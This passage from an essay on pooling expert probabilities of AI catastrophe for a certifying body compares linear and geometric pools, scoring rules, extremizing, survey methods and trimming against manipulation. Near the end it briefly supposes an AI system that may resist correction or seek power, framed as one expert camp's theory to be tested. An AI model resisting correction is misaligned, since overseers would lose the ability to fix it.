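| Pool first, then update | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| Update first, then pool | 5.5% | 0.6% |

With the linear pool, the body would certify if it pooled first and refuse if it updated first, even with the same experts and evidence. A developer with a good test result would therefore benefit from withholding it until the experts had reported. Dietrich and List warn of such manipulation, and add that someone might also time a disclosure out of an honest wish to improve the group's opinion.

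The geometric pool gives the same answer in either order, a property that statisticians call external Bayesianity. The proof is short. Evidence that everyone reads in the same way adds the same constant, c, to everyone's log-odds (in this example c is about −1.1). Because the weights add up to 1,

w₁(ℓ₁ + c) + … + wₙ(ℓₙ + c) = (w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ) + c.

The left side is the result of updating first and the right side is the result of pooling first.

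Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions only the geometric pool is externally Bayesian. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described the whole class of externally Bayesian rules, which includes variants of the geometric pool in which the experts' weights depend on their opinions. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions that exclude these variants too technical to be compelling, so external Bayesianity is a good reason to use some form of geometric pool, but a weaker reason to use the standard one.

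Linear pooling almost always gives a different result depending on whether the experts' probabilities are pooled before or after updating on new evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* presents a theorem that Albert Madansky proved in 1964. For two experts, the order makes no difference only if one expert has all the weight, both give the evidence the same probability beforehand, or both would give the event the same probability once they had the evidence. Experts who disagree about catastrophe will seldom meet either of the last two conditions.

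Elkin and Pettigrew nevertheless doubt that this counts heavily against linear pooling. They imagine two people whose opinions start with equal weight. One thinks it very likely that a certain horse won yesterday's race, and the other thinks it very unlikely. When they learn that the horse won, the first person's opinion should get more weight than the second's. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that linear pooling gives the same result before or after updating on the evidence if each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability the expert gave the evidence.

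Suppose a safe system had a 90% chance of producing the reassuring result in the safety test and a dangerous one had a 30% chance. Expert A then gave the result a probability of 89.94%, and E gave it 60%. Raiffa's formula lowers E's weight from 20% to 14.4%, and the linear pool of the updated estimates becomes 4.1%, the same as when the body pools first and then updates.

Raiffa's correction works, but the body has to apply it after every piece of evidence. A body that polls its experts again with equal weights will get 5.5%. If it uses a linear pool, it should therefore decide in advance whether to pool before or after the tests, or keep a running record of the weights.

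The body faces a different problem if it justifies the linear pool by its trust in each expert. Suppose it would adopt A's probability if it heard only from A, and E's if it heard only from E. Gallow's *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* shows that the body cannot consistently also plan to take a weighted average of the two whenever they differ, unless it is certain they will agree.

If the body treats A as fully reliable when heard alone, it believes 1% after A says 1%. That 1% must equal the average of what the body expects to believe after also hearing E. Because that later belief will lie between 1% and E's answer, the body must expect E's answer to be 1% on average. If the body also treats E as fully reliable when heard alone, then whatever E says, it must expect A's answer to match on average. Two forecasts cannot differ if each equals the expected value of the other. A body that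 averages two conflicting experts is therefore treating at least one of them as less than fully reliable when heard alone.

### When someone divides catastrophe into kinds

A certifying body might reasonably ask for separate probabilities of extinction and of a permanent loss of control that people survive. Suppose each expert keeps the same total probability of catastrophe, but A, B and C assign nine-tenths of it to loss of control without extinction, while D and E assign nine-tenths to extinction.

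| | Extinction | Loss of control without extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.05% | 0.45% | 0.5% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1% |
| D | 4.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| E | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 9.9% | 1.4% | 11.3% |
| Geometric pool | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The linear pool's total is still 11.3%, but the geometric pool has fallen from 1.9% to 1.2% only because the body asked a more detailed question. The experts disagree about which kind of catastrophe to expect, so each kind gets some very low estimates, which sharply lower a geometric pool. If the experts had divided their totals 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, the geometric pool would have fallen to 0.4%.

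Dividing catastrophe into kinds lowers the geometric pool, unless all the experts divide their totals in the same proportions, in which case it stays the same. Dividing the safe outcome has the opposite effect. If the body asked about two ways things could go well, and A, B and C disagreed with D and E about those in the same 9-to-1 proportions, the pooled chance of catastrophe would rise to 3.0%. Someone who knew roughly what the experts thought could therefore push the result in either direction by choosing the list of outcomes.

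Geometric pooling can change a probability that all the experts agree on. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain, but one thinks light rain is twice as likely as heavy rain and the other thinks the reverse. Geometric pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises the chance of no rain to just over 51%.

People who have noticed this effect disagree about what to blame. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* discusses a case by Alex Mennen in which merging two of three outcomes moves a geometric pool from 33.3% to 32.5%. Mennen blames the pooling rule. The essay instead blames the merging, arguing that ordinary Bayesian updating has the same difficulty. How strongly evidence counts against "B or C" depends on how likely B and C were beforehand.

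That defence is fair as far as it goes, since nobody gives up Bayes' rule for this reason. A correct level of detail would help a certifying body more, but the essay does not identify one. The body can best protect itself by fixing the list of outcomes before it consults any experts. A simple division into catastrophe and no catastrophe has the advantage of matching the decision the body must make.

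The linear pool avoids this difficulty because it calculates each event's probability using only the probabilities that the experts gave to that event, a property known as eventwise independence. According to Dietrich and List, János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, that linear pools are the only rules with this property that also preserve unanimous opinions when there are more than two possible outcomes.

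Let x be the list of the experts' probabilities for extinction and y the list for loss of control without extinction. A rule with eventwise independence turns x into a group probability D(x) and y into D(y). The full proof shows that D must be the same function for every event. Because the two outcomes exclude each other, the group probability that one or the other happens is both D(x + y) and D(x) + D(y). The only functions that make these equal and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums. Preserving unanimity then requires the weights to add up to 1.

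Eventwise independence forces the body to use the same weights for every event, even if it would rather rely mainly on a biologist for one kind of catastrophe and on a computer scientist for another. If the two kinds are mutually exclusive and each expert gives the kind they know about 60%, a body that believed both experts would have probabilities adding up to 120%. Dietrich and List also find eventwise independence implausible for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind", where they think the group should consider the experts' views on snow and on wind.

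### Why no rule has every attractive property

Any rule that preserves unanimity and has eventwise independence is a linear pool, and a linear pool with fixed weights is externally Bayesian only if one expert has all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no rule can have all three properties unless it makes one expert a dictator. This result requires at least three possible outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a body that asks only whether a catastrophe will happen. With only two outcomes, the geometric pool also has eventwise independence, because it depends only on the experts' probabilities of catastrophe. The result does apply if the body wants consistent probabilities for different kinds of catastrophe.

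Another attractive property is that if every expert thinks two events are independent, the pooled probabilities also treat them as independent. Neither rule guarantees this. Suppose a system has two safeguards, and two experts agree that a failure of one would not make a failure of the other any more likely. The first expert gives each safeguard a 1% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 0.01%. The second gives each a 50% chance, so the chance that both fail is 25%. The linear pool gives each safeguard a 25.5% chance of failing but puts the chance that both fail at 12.5%, almost double the 6.5% that independence would imply. A geometric pool over the four combinations of success and failure preserves independence in this example, but with longer lists of outcomes, no geometric pool does so for every pair of events.

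Elkin and Pettigrew consider this failure serious, because a group that bets on such probabilities can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Dietrich and List are less troubled, because some judgements of independence are accidental and only those that reflect causes seem worth preserving. The linear pool's answer is also easy to defend in the example. If the first safeguard fails, that is evidence that the second expert was right about the quality of the engineering, so the other safeguard is more likely to fail too. A body that multiplied the two pooled figures to get 6.5% would understate the danger by almost half.

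Which property to give up depends on what the pooled number is for. Dietrich and List argue that the linear pool can be justified as a fair way of representing the experts, but not as the probability that their evidence best supports. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that linear pooling preserves a consensus among the experts about the evidence and that other rules do not. Dietrich and List test respect for evidence by asking whether the timing of an update matters, while Evans and Guo ask whether agreement about what the evidence shows survives the pooling.

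### Scoring rules and a worst-case guarantee

The choice between the pools also reflects a view about which forecasting errors matter most. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters in such a way that they do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Two such rules are common. The quadratic score is twice the probability given to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecaster's probabilities. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

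Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, showed that each score leads naturally to one of the two pools. Their method measures how much an expert's score depends on the outcome by subtracting the score if catastrophe does not happen from the score if it does. For an expert who gives catastrophe a probability of p, this difference is 4p − 2 under the quadratic score. Under the logarithmic score it is ln p − ln(1 − p), which is the expert's log-odds. The pooled forecast is the one whose difference equals the weighted average of the experts' differences. Averaging 4p − 2 gives the linear pool, and averaging log-odds gives the geometric pool.

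They then proved a guarantee for this forecast. Suppose a client pays the certifying body for its forecast according to one of the scores, and the body pays each expert the same score on the expert's own forecast, multiplied by that expert's weight. The pool that matches the score gives the body the largest profit it can be sure of, and the profit is the same whether or not catastrophe happens. This profit is also the amount by which the body's score beats the average score it would get by adopting the forecast of one expert, drawn at random according to the weights.

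On the example panel, the body's profits would be as follows.

| Score | Pool | Profit if no catastrophe | Profit if catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Linear | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Quadratic | Geometric | 0.10 | −0.28 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 0.03 | 1.92 |
| Logarithmic | Geometric | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Each pool does best in the worst case under its own score, so the body can't use this result to choose a pool until it has chosen a score. Neyman and Roughgarden describe that choice as a value judgement. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are very different under the logarithmic score but almost the same under the quadratic score. That difference should matter much more to a body with a break-even probability of 0.2% than to one with a break-even probability of 10%. Neyman observes in a later thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), that both scores are common in practice but the linear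 pool is far more widely used than the geometric.

The "worst case" in the theorem is the worst score for the forecaster, not the worst outcome for humanity. Under the logarithmic score, a body using the linear pool would score 0.10 lower than with the geometric pool in the safe case and 1.79 higher in the catastrophic one. This trade is a mistake by the theorem's criterion, which depends only on the smaller of the two profits. But a body that would much rather raise a false alarm than miss a real danger could sensibly make it.

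The guarantee also holds whatever the experts know and however they came to disagree. That makes it robust, but it also means the theorem cannot show which pool is closer to the true probability, which depends on where the experts' estimates come from. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes settings in which different rules, including the plain average, are exactly right.

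## Which pooling rule suits experts who disagree about AI?

The right pooling rule depends on how the experts arrived at their estimates. If each of the five ran different tests, their estimates contain five pieces of evidence. If they all read the same results but hold rival theories of how AI systems behave, those theories cannot all be right, and a certifying body should combine the estimates differently.

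Tanel Tammet, Priit Järv and Dirk Draheim of Tallinn University of Technology took this approach in their August 2026 paper, *Every pooling rule has its world*. They worked out when each common rule is exact, then measured how much worse the other rules perform in those conditions.

### When each rule is exact

Averaging probabilities gives the exact answer when one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. In the paper's example, a claim about "Cambridge" may refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall chance is 55%. Similarly, the linear pool's 11.3% is correct for the example panel if exactly one of the five experts understands the AI system and the body has no idea which.

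Multiplying the experts' odds gives the correct combined odds when they started from the same prior probability and then each saw independent evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50% and each reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Together their evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, which is higher than either estimate. If the prior is not 50%, multiplying counts it once per expert, so the certifying body must divide the product by the prior odds once for every expert after the first.

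This rule is hard to use for AI because its result depends heavily on the prior. If the example panel's five estimates came from independent evidence, the combined probability would be as follows.

| Prior that all five experts shared | Combined probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 374 million |
| 5% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 81% |

A lower shared prior leads to a higher pooled probability of catastrophe. If the experts all started at 50%, four of them found strong evidence of safety and E found no evidence either way. If they started at 0.5%, B found no evidence either way and A found moderately reassuring evidence, but E found something alarming enough to multiply the odds of catastrophe by 199. With a break-even probability of 4.8%, the body would certify only if the shared prior was above about 1.5%. Nobody knows what prior to use for an AI catastrophe,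 and the experts probably don't share one.

The geometric pool is exact in narrower cases, such as when all the experts are repeating the same evidence, which multiplying their odds would count several times. But experts who share their evidence and prior, and who reason correctly, will all give the same number, and any average will return that number. This case therefore cannot justify using the geometric pool for estimates that range from 0.1% to 50%.

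Averaging log-odds is also exact for two experts who have independent evidence and a prior of 50%, but who each report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. The average of their reports then equals the sum of the justified log-odds, which is the correct pooled figure. With five experts, each would have to exaggerate fivefold. Expert A, who said 0.1%, would then have had evidence for a probability of about 20%.

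The last case is more relevant to safety testing. Suppose two teams test a system. One sees 12 failures in 20 tasks, the other sees 18 in 20, and each reports a full probability distribution for the failure rate. The geometric pool of the two distributions is what one team would believe after 15 failures in 20. Multiplying the distributions would treat the results as 30 failures in 40, which is right only if the teams used different tasks. When nobody knows how much the tests overlap, the geometric pool avoids counting any task twice. It would suit testers who report failure rates better than experts who are guessing at the chance of a single unprecedented event.

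### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues ran simulations with two sources, typically for 100,000 rounds. In each round, an imaginary bettor divides all their money between "yes" and "no" at even odds, in proportion to the pooled probability. They measured error by how many doublings per round the bettor's wealth falls behind that of someone who divides their money in proportion to the true probability.

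| Situation | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two alternatives holds | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, prior of 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

These losses build up. At 0.089 per round, a bettor has about 1/478 of the better-informed bettor's wealth after 100 rounds.

The near tie between the linear and geometric pools in the first situation depends on the estimates used in the simulation. If the two alternatives were A's 0.1% and E's 50%, the true probability would be 25% and the geometric pool would give 3%. Its loss would be 0.48 per round, more than 200 times the figure in the table. The choice between the two pools therefore matters little for moderate estimates but becomes important when experts are as far apart as 0.1% and 50%.

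Some ways of checking accuracy cannot detect such errors at all. With two sources, all three rules give a figure above 50% in exactly the same cases, namely when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. Anyone who only checks whether a forecast fell on the right side of 50% will therefore find the rules equally good. (With three or more experts they can differ even there. Estimates of 99%, 20% and 20% have a linear pool of 46% and a geometric pool of 65%.)

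The choice of pooling rule matters more when one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. In another simulation, a system must either send an answer for human review or release it and risk a fault. Review is worthwhile if the probability of a fault exceeds a threshold, which is the cost of review divided by the loss from a fault. When the sources had independent evidence and the threshold was 0.5, all the rules performed equally well. At a threshold of 0.2, the linear and geometric pools led to worse decisions than multiplied odds. In one example, the avoidable expense was 0.182 per round, against a minimum of 0.165. Certification is a similar decision, usually with a much lower threshold.

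### The argument between Sevilla and Ord

In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, and the philosopher Toby Ord argued online about which pool to prefer. Sevilla recommended the geometric pool as the default. He cited its external Bayesianity and its record in forecasting, and he also argued that the linear pool discards what confident experts know. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with privileged information gives it one in 1,000. If the insider's estimate drops to one in 10,000, the linear pool stays at about 5%, while the geometric pool falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

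Ord replied that this sensitivity leads to bad decisions when the stakes are large. He imagined a choice between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with a probability that one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 under the linear pool and about 5 under the geometric pool, so it beats the sure gain only under the linear pool. If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the gamble is worth less than the sure gain under the geometric pool even when the prize is 500,000. Ord thought it plainly wrong to turn down that gamble when one of the two experts still puts the chance at 10%.

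The same thing can happen in a certification. If the panel consisted only of E, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and a colleague who puts it at one in a billion, the geometric pool would be about 0.003%. The body would certify despite E's estimate, even if the loss from catastrophe were 30,000 times the benefit.

Ord also gave an example in which averaging probabilities goes wrong. Two experts put the chance that an institution fails in any given year at 10% and 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, which implies an expected lifespan of about 20 years. The geometric pool is about 1%, which implies about 100 years. But if one expert is right and nobody knows which, the body should average the two expected lifespans, 10 years and 1,000 years, to get 505. Ord argues that the body should calculate whatever it cares about under each expert's view before averaging.

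The linear pool is right for a single deployment, but it becomes misleading if a certificate covers several and the body treats it as a known failure rate for each. Suppose each expert on the example panel gives a constant chance of catastrophe per deployment, and the certificate allows ten. If the body applies the pooled 11.3% each time, it will put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 70%. If it instead calculates the ten-deployment risk under each expert's figure and averages the five results, it will get 31%. The first method is misleading because a few successful deployments would be evidence that E was wrong, so the risk from later ones would be lower.

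Sevilla conceded that averaging probabilities (the linear pool) is correct for models that start from mutually exclusive assumptions. He still preferred the geometric pool for what he called all-considered views, where each expert has already weighed the competing arguments. In his summary, the linear pool suits hedgehogs, who reason from one big idea, and the geometric pool suits foxes, who draw on many. He admitted that this was more an intuition than an argument.

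Ord's last example shows how both pools can go wrong. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately gives the third player a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, so the third player is certain to win, but every kind of average gives 50%. To get the right answer from the two players' numbers, someone would have to know what each player saw and how those observations are related.

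### The case for averaging, and its critics

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues more strongly against the geometric pool. In its example, one expert is well calibrated and has taken all the evidence into account, the others add no information, and nobody can tell which expert is which. Averaging probabilities is then correct. It is also safer when some experts are unreliable, because no single estimate can move a large panel's average probability far.

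The essay also argues that an estimate close to zero need not rest on strong evidence. An expert who thinks a coin is fair gives any particular sequence of 20 flips a chance of about one in a million. If another expert gives one sequence a 10% chance, that figure is less extreme, but only the second expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin. Similarly, if new technologies almost never threaten humanity, E needs strong evidence to justify an estimate of 50%.

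One of the essay's readers offered a good counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The linear pool is about 1%, which would make the ticket an excellent buy. In another reader's good counterexample, the ten numbers are the same but the tenth person is right. The ten people are estimating the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine calculate how rarely such a sequence would occur by chance, while the tenth looks it up and finds that it belongs to the virus that causes COVID-19.

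A third reader built a simulation in which the probability of an event drifts as evidence accumulates, and each expert looks at it once, at a random moment. Experts who look later know more, so their estimates tend to be closer to 0% or 100%. The geometric pool gives such estimates more influence, and it beat the linear pool across a wide range of settings. The essay's author found this case compelling. However, the simulation starts at 50%. If it started at 1%, an expert who reported 50% would almost certainly have looked late, and the geometric pool would give that expert much less influence than the linear pool.

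### What the forecasting record shows

Sevilla's strongest evidence came from forecasts whose outcomes are known. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric pool was more accurate than the linear pool or the median, though some more complex methods did better. In 1978, David Seaver tested 11 groups of four people on general-knowledge questions and found little difference between the geometric and linear pools. Their estimates were all between 5% and 95%, where the two pools give similar results.

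A larger comparison used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. It measured accuracy with the Brier score and the log loss, which are the quadratic and logarithmic scores rewritten so that lower is better.

| Rule | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Log loss, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier score, equal weights | Log loss, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
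| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Geometric pool | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |

The geometric pool did best on every measure, but the weights mattered more than the pooling rule. A linear pool that favoured recent forecasts beat a geometric pool that weighted all forecasts equally. A certifying body may therefore gain more accuracy by asking its experts to update their estimates just before it decides than by changing its pooling rule.

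Another explanation for the geometric pool's lead is that the forecasters were underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 50%. The geometric pool usually gives a more extreme probability than the linear pool, so it would have done better even if it made no better use of what the forecasters knew. Sevilla tested this on 899 Metaculus questions by setting each pool's extremeness to the level that worked best in hindsight. The gap in log loss shrank from 0.022 to 0.005, so most of the lead seems to have come from correcting underconfidence.

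### Extremizing

Forecasters call this kind of adjustment extremizing. It usually means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which moves the probability further from 50%. The rationale is that each expert is cautious because they have only part of the evidence, while the group as a whole has enough to be more confident.

The best extremizing factor depends on how much evidence the experts share. In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, it was 2 for two sources with independent evidence and 1 (no extremizing) for two sources with the same evidence. When each source had one shared observation and one of its own, the best factor was 1.2, but still left an error of 0.044 doublings per round because the correct adjustment varied from case to case.

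Satopää and colleagues found that the best factor for their data was between 1.16 and 3.92. For the example panel, a factor of 1.16 lowers the geometric pool's 1.9% to 1.0%, and a factor of 3.92 lowers it to about one in 5 million. A body whose threshold is between those two probabilities could either certify or refuse by choosing a different factor from that range.

Extremizing away from 50% also assumes that 50% is what the experts would have said before they saw any evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden have analysed a version that moves the estimate away from the prior instead. For large panels they recommend a factor of about 1.73, provided that each additional expert brings less new information than the one before. On the 899 Metaculus questions, this approach did best with a prior of 36%, the share of questions that had turned out "yes". (Nobody could have known that share in advance.)

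Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 lowers the example panel's 1.9% to 0.3% if the prior is 50%. It raises the figure to 2.6% if the prior is 1%, and to 7.8%, which is high enough to block certification, if the prior is 0.1%. Without a prior, the certifying body can't know whether extremizing should lower or raise the panel's estimate. Even on Metaculus, the benefit of extremizing may have been temporary, since by the site's own measure its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards. A certifying body with no comparable record for its experts has no good reason to extremize.

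### Does this record apply to a single catastrophe?

Sevilla argued in the comments under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) that the geometric pool performs best on complex events. He added that abandoning it for AI risk would be odd without strong evidence or a clear theoretical reason.

The geometric pool does well when people who give very low probabilities have good grounds for their confidence. Metaculus scores forecasters on every answer, so anyone who carelessly says 1% will soon see their score fall. An AI expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million isn't tested in this way.

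The questions are also very different. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction caused by AI is far more unusual than even geopolitical events. It also argues that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents, where people have looked for precedents, don't show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If so, an expert's low estimate reflects a theory of AI much more than experience with similar cases.

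Finally, the Brier score gives equal weight to every decision threshold between 0% and 100%, so only about 5% of it depends on thresholds below 5%, where a cautious certifying body would operate. This objection is weaker than the others because the log loss gives much more weight to those low thresholds, and the geometric pool scored best on it too.

In principle, experience could settle the matter. If panels like this one judged 23 deployments and no catastrophe followed, that outcome would favour 1.9% over 11.3% by about ten to one. But the body would have to allow 23 deployments, each of which might cause a catastrophe. Until then, the forecasting record is only weak evidence about the example panel, though it is good evidence about experts who hold different information and whose forecasts are scored.

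### How one survey produced 1.6%

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), estimated a 1.6% chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe once someone has invented artificial general intelligence. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, using a model by Joe Carlsmith in which six things must all happen before a catastrophe. Respondents gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had occurred. The average answers for the six steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gives 18.7%.

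Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. Low answers affect the product more than high ones, because a single 10% cuts it to a tenth and even a 100% can't raise it. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, while around 5% were at 50% or more. The geometric pool of all 5,000 was 1.6%.

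The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord on why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain 10 billion alien civilisations or none, the expected number would be 5 billion, but seeing none would be no surprise. The average is a poor guide to the chance of seeing none.

When the risk of catastrophe is itself uncertain, the overall probability is the average across the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is zero or 50%, the risk is 25%. Bates describes the artificial forecasts as possible worlds that we might live in. If so, the 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, which is already more than Bates's figure of 1.6%. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Schukraft's announcement, argued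 that the headline figure should have been the average of the probabilities, 9.7%. With a break-even probability of 4.8%, the body would certify on Bates's figure and refuse on Stein-Perlman's.

Sevilla replied that the geometric pool was not the main problem. He objected to mixing different people's answers as if the steps were independent, and said that Bates should have pooled each respondent's total. The result then depends heavily on which total is used. The geometric pool is 23.2% if the total is what each person said when asked directly about the overall risk, but 2.3% if it is the product of that person's six answers. Because the same people gave both sets of answers, a body that breaks its question into steps should also ask for the total and have the experts explain any large difference before pooling their answers.

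Bates gives less weight to the 1.6% than to the spread of results, and recommends much more effort to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. This is good advice whichever pooling rule the body uses. The uncertainty about which world we live in is also an argument for averaging probabilities in the meantime, since averaging is correct when there are two possible worlds with different risks.

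### Different evidence or rival pictures?

A certifying body can find out which kind of disagreement it has by collecting the experts' estimates privately, having them share their evidence and reasoning, and then asking for their estimates again.

If the experts disagreed because they had different evidence, the second set of estimates should be much closer together. Suppose the five estimates are now 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. The linear pool is then 2.2% and the geometric pool is 1.9%, so the choice between them makes little difference. But the geometric pool was also 1.9% before the discussion, when E's estimate was 50%, so it does not distinguish a panel that nearly agrees from one with a member who thinks catastrophe is as likely as not.

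If the estimates stay far apart, the experts probably hold competing views of how AI behaves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives some evidence for this. Weeks of discussion between people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical hardly moved either group. The questions that mattered most to the worried group were mainly about whether researchers can align AI systems with human intentions, while those that mattered most to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would demonstrably seek power in harmful ways. So answering one group's questions would often do little to persuade the other.

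The body can then pool in two stages. Suppose A, B and C think of the system as a controllable tool, while D and E think of it as an agent that may resist correction. The experts within each camp share a theory and differ mainly in how they read the evidence, so geometric pooling is reasonable there. The geometric pool is 0.4% for the first camp and 18.7% for the second. Only one of the two theories can be right, so the body should average these two probabilities, weighting each by how likely it thinks that camp's theory is.

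With equal weights, the result is 9.5%. The body should refuse certification if it gives the agent theory more than a 24% chance of being right, and certify if the chance is lower. It can investigate how likely the theory is, for example by testing whether the system resists correction. It should not base the weights on how many panelists support each theory. The agent theory has two supporters among the five panelists only because of whom the body invited.

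## Should extreme estimates be trimmed or given less weight?

Both pools use all five estimates. A certifying body could instead discard the extreme estimates or reduce their influence, or it could weight each expert by their accuracy on questions with known answers. Discarding the extremes sharply lowers the example panel's combined estimate, while weighting by accuracy could raise or lower it.

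### Three ways to limit extremes

A trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. A winsorised mean keeps every expert but replaces each extreme estimate with the next most extreme one, so E's 50% becomes 5%, matching D's, and A's 0.1% becomes 0.5%, matching B's. Trimming until only the middle estimate is left gives the median.

| Rule | Estimates averaged | Result |
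|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 50% | 11.3% |
| Winsorised mean | 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 5% | 2.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5%, 1%, 5% | 2.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Linear pool without E | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% | 1.7% |
| Linear pool without A | 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 50% | 14.1% |

Trimming removes equal numbers of high and low estimates, but on a panel where most estimates are near zero, removing the high ones changes the linear pool much more. Dropping only the pessimist, E, takes the linear pool from 11.3% to 1.7%, while dropping only the optimist, A, takes it to 14.1%. Removing one estimate from each end therefore has nearly the same effect on the linear pool as removing E alone. The effect is much smaller on the log-odds scale, where A lies 3.0 below the panel's average and E lies 3.9 above it. Dropping both lowers the geometric pool only from 1.9% to 1.4%.

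A larger panel doesn't help preserve extreme estimates if the certifying body trims a fixed share of the answers. Nine of the 59 answers at the Summit on Existential Security were 70% or more, and trimming a fifth of the answers from each end would remove all nine.

### Errors and exaggeration

Some estimates are extreme because of a mistake. Suppose a form asks for a probability between 0 and 1, and E, who means 0.5%, types "0.5". This error raises the linear pool from 1.4% to 11.3%, which blocks certification. It would raise the trimmed mean only from 0.7% to 2.2%. An expert might also have misread the question, for example by including catastrophes unrelated to the system under review.

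Trimming cannot catch the opposite error. If E believes 50% and the form records 0.5%, the wrong figure looks just like B's and is not trimmed. With five experts, the body can ask each one to confirm and explain their number, which should catch mistakes in both directions. Trimming is more useful in a survey of thousands, where nobody can call all the respondents.

Asking for confirmation does not stop deliberate exaggeration. Suppose E really believes 10%. An honest report would give a linear pool of 3.3%, and the body would certify at the 4.8% break-even probability. By saying 50%, E raises the pool to 11.3% and blocks certification. The median is 1% in both cases. An expert above the median can't raise it by going higher, and would only lower it by dropping below it. So an expert who wants the group's figure to be as close as possible to their own estimate can do no better under the median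 than to report honestly. (C, who is in the middle, could move the median to anywhere between 0.5% and 5%, but it already equals C's estimate.)

The trimmed mean protects less well than the median against extreme estimates. E cannot raise the trimmed mean, but if D says 50% instead of 5%, it rises from 2.2% to 17.2%. If D and E both say 99%, it reaches 33.5%, while the median stays at 1%.

Banks have manipulated benchmark interest rates that were set by a trimmed mean. Libor and Euribor determined payments on many financial contracts. Their administrators collected daily submissions from a panel of banks, dropped roughly the top and bottom 15–25%, and averaged the rest. According to the consultancy Oxera, a US Department of Justice investigation found that manipulated submissions from Barclays affected the published rate on some occasions. *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor*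 (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2017) analysed individual banks' submissions and found that other procedures could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation. An earlier version, *Are interest rate fixings fixed?*, considered attempts by up to three banks at once and found that a large panel and a median both substantially reduced individual banks' influence, compared with the trimmed mean.

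There is also a proof in favour of trimming, in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024). The paper considers a panel in which up to k members are dishonest, know the truth, see everyone else's answers and can collude. It judges each rule for combining the answers by its worst-case shortfall against an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest answers and knows how the experts' information is related. If the dishonest share is small enough, the best rule is to drop the k highest and k lowest answers and average the rest.

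However, the conditions fit a certification poorly. Experts in the model answer only "high" or "low", and all are equally accurate. A "high" answer means the event is more likely than not, but nobody on the example panel puts catastrophe above 50%. The result also depends on measuring absolute error, which treats a false alarm and a missed catastrophe as equally bad. Under squared error, a different rule is optimal. When Guo and Kong allow a wider range of answers and of relations between the experts' information, they find that a small group of dishonest experts can do serious damage.

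### When trimming improves forecasts

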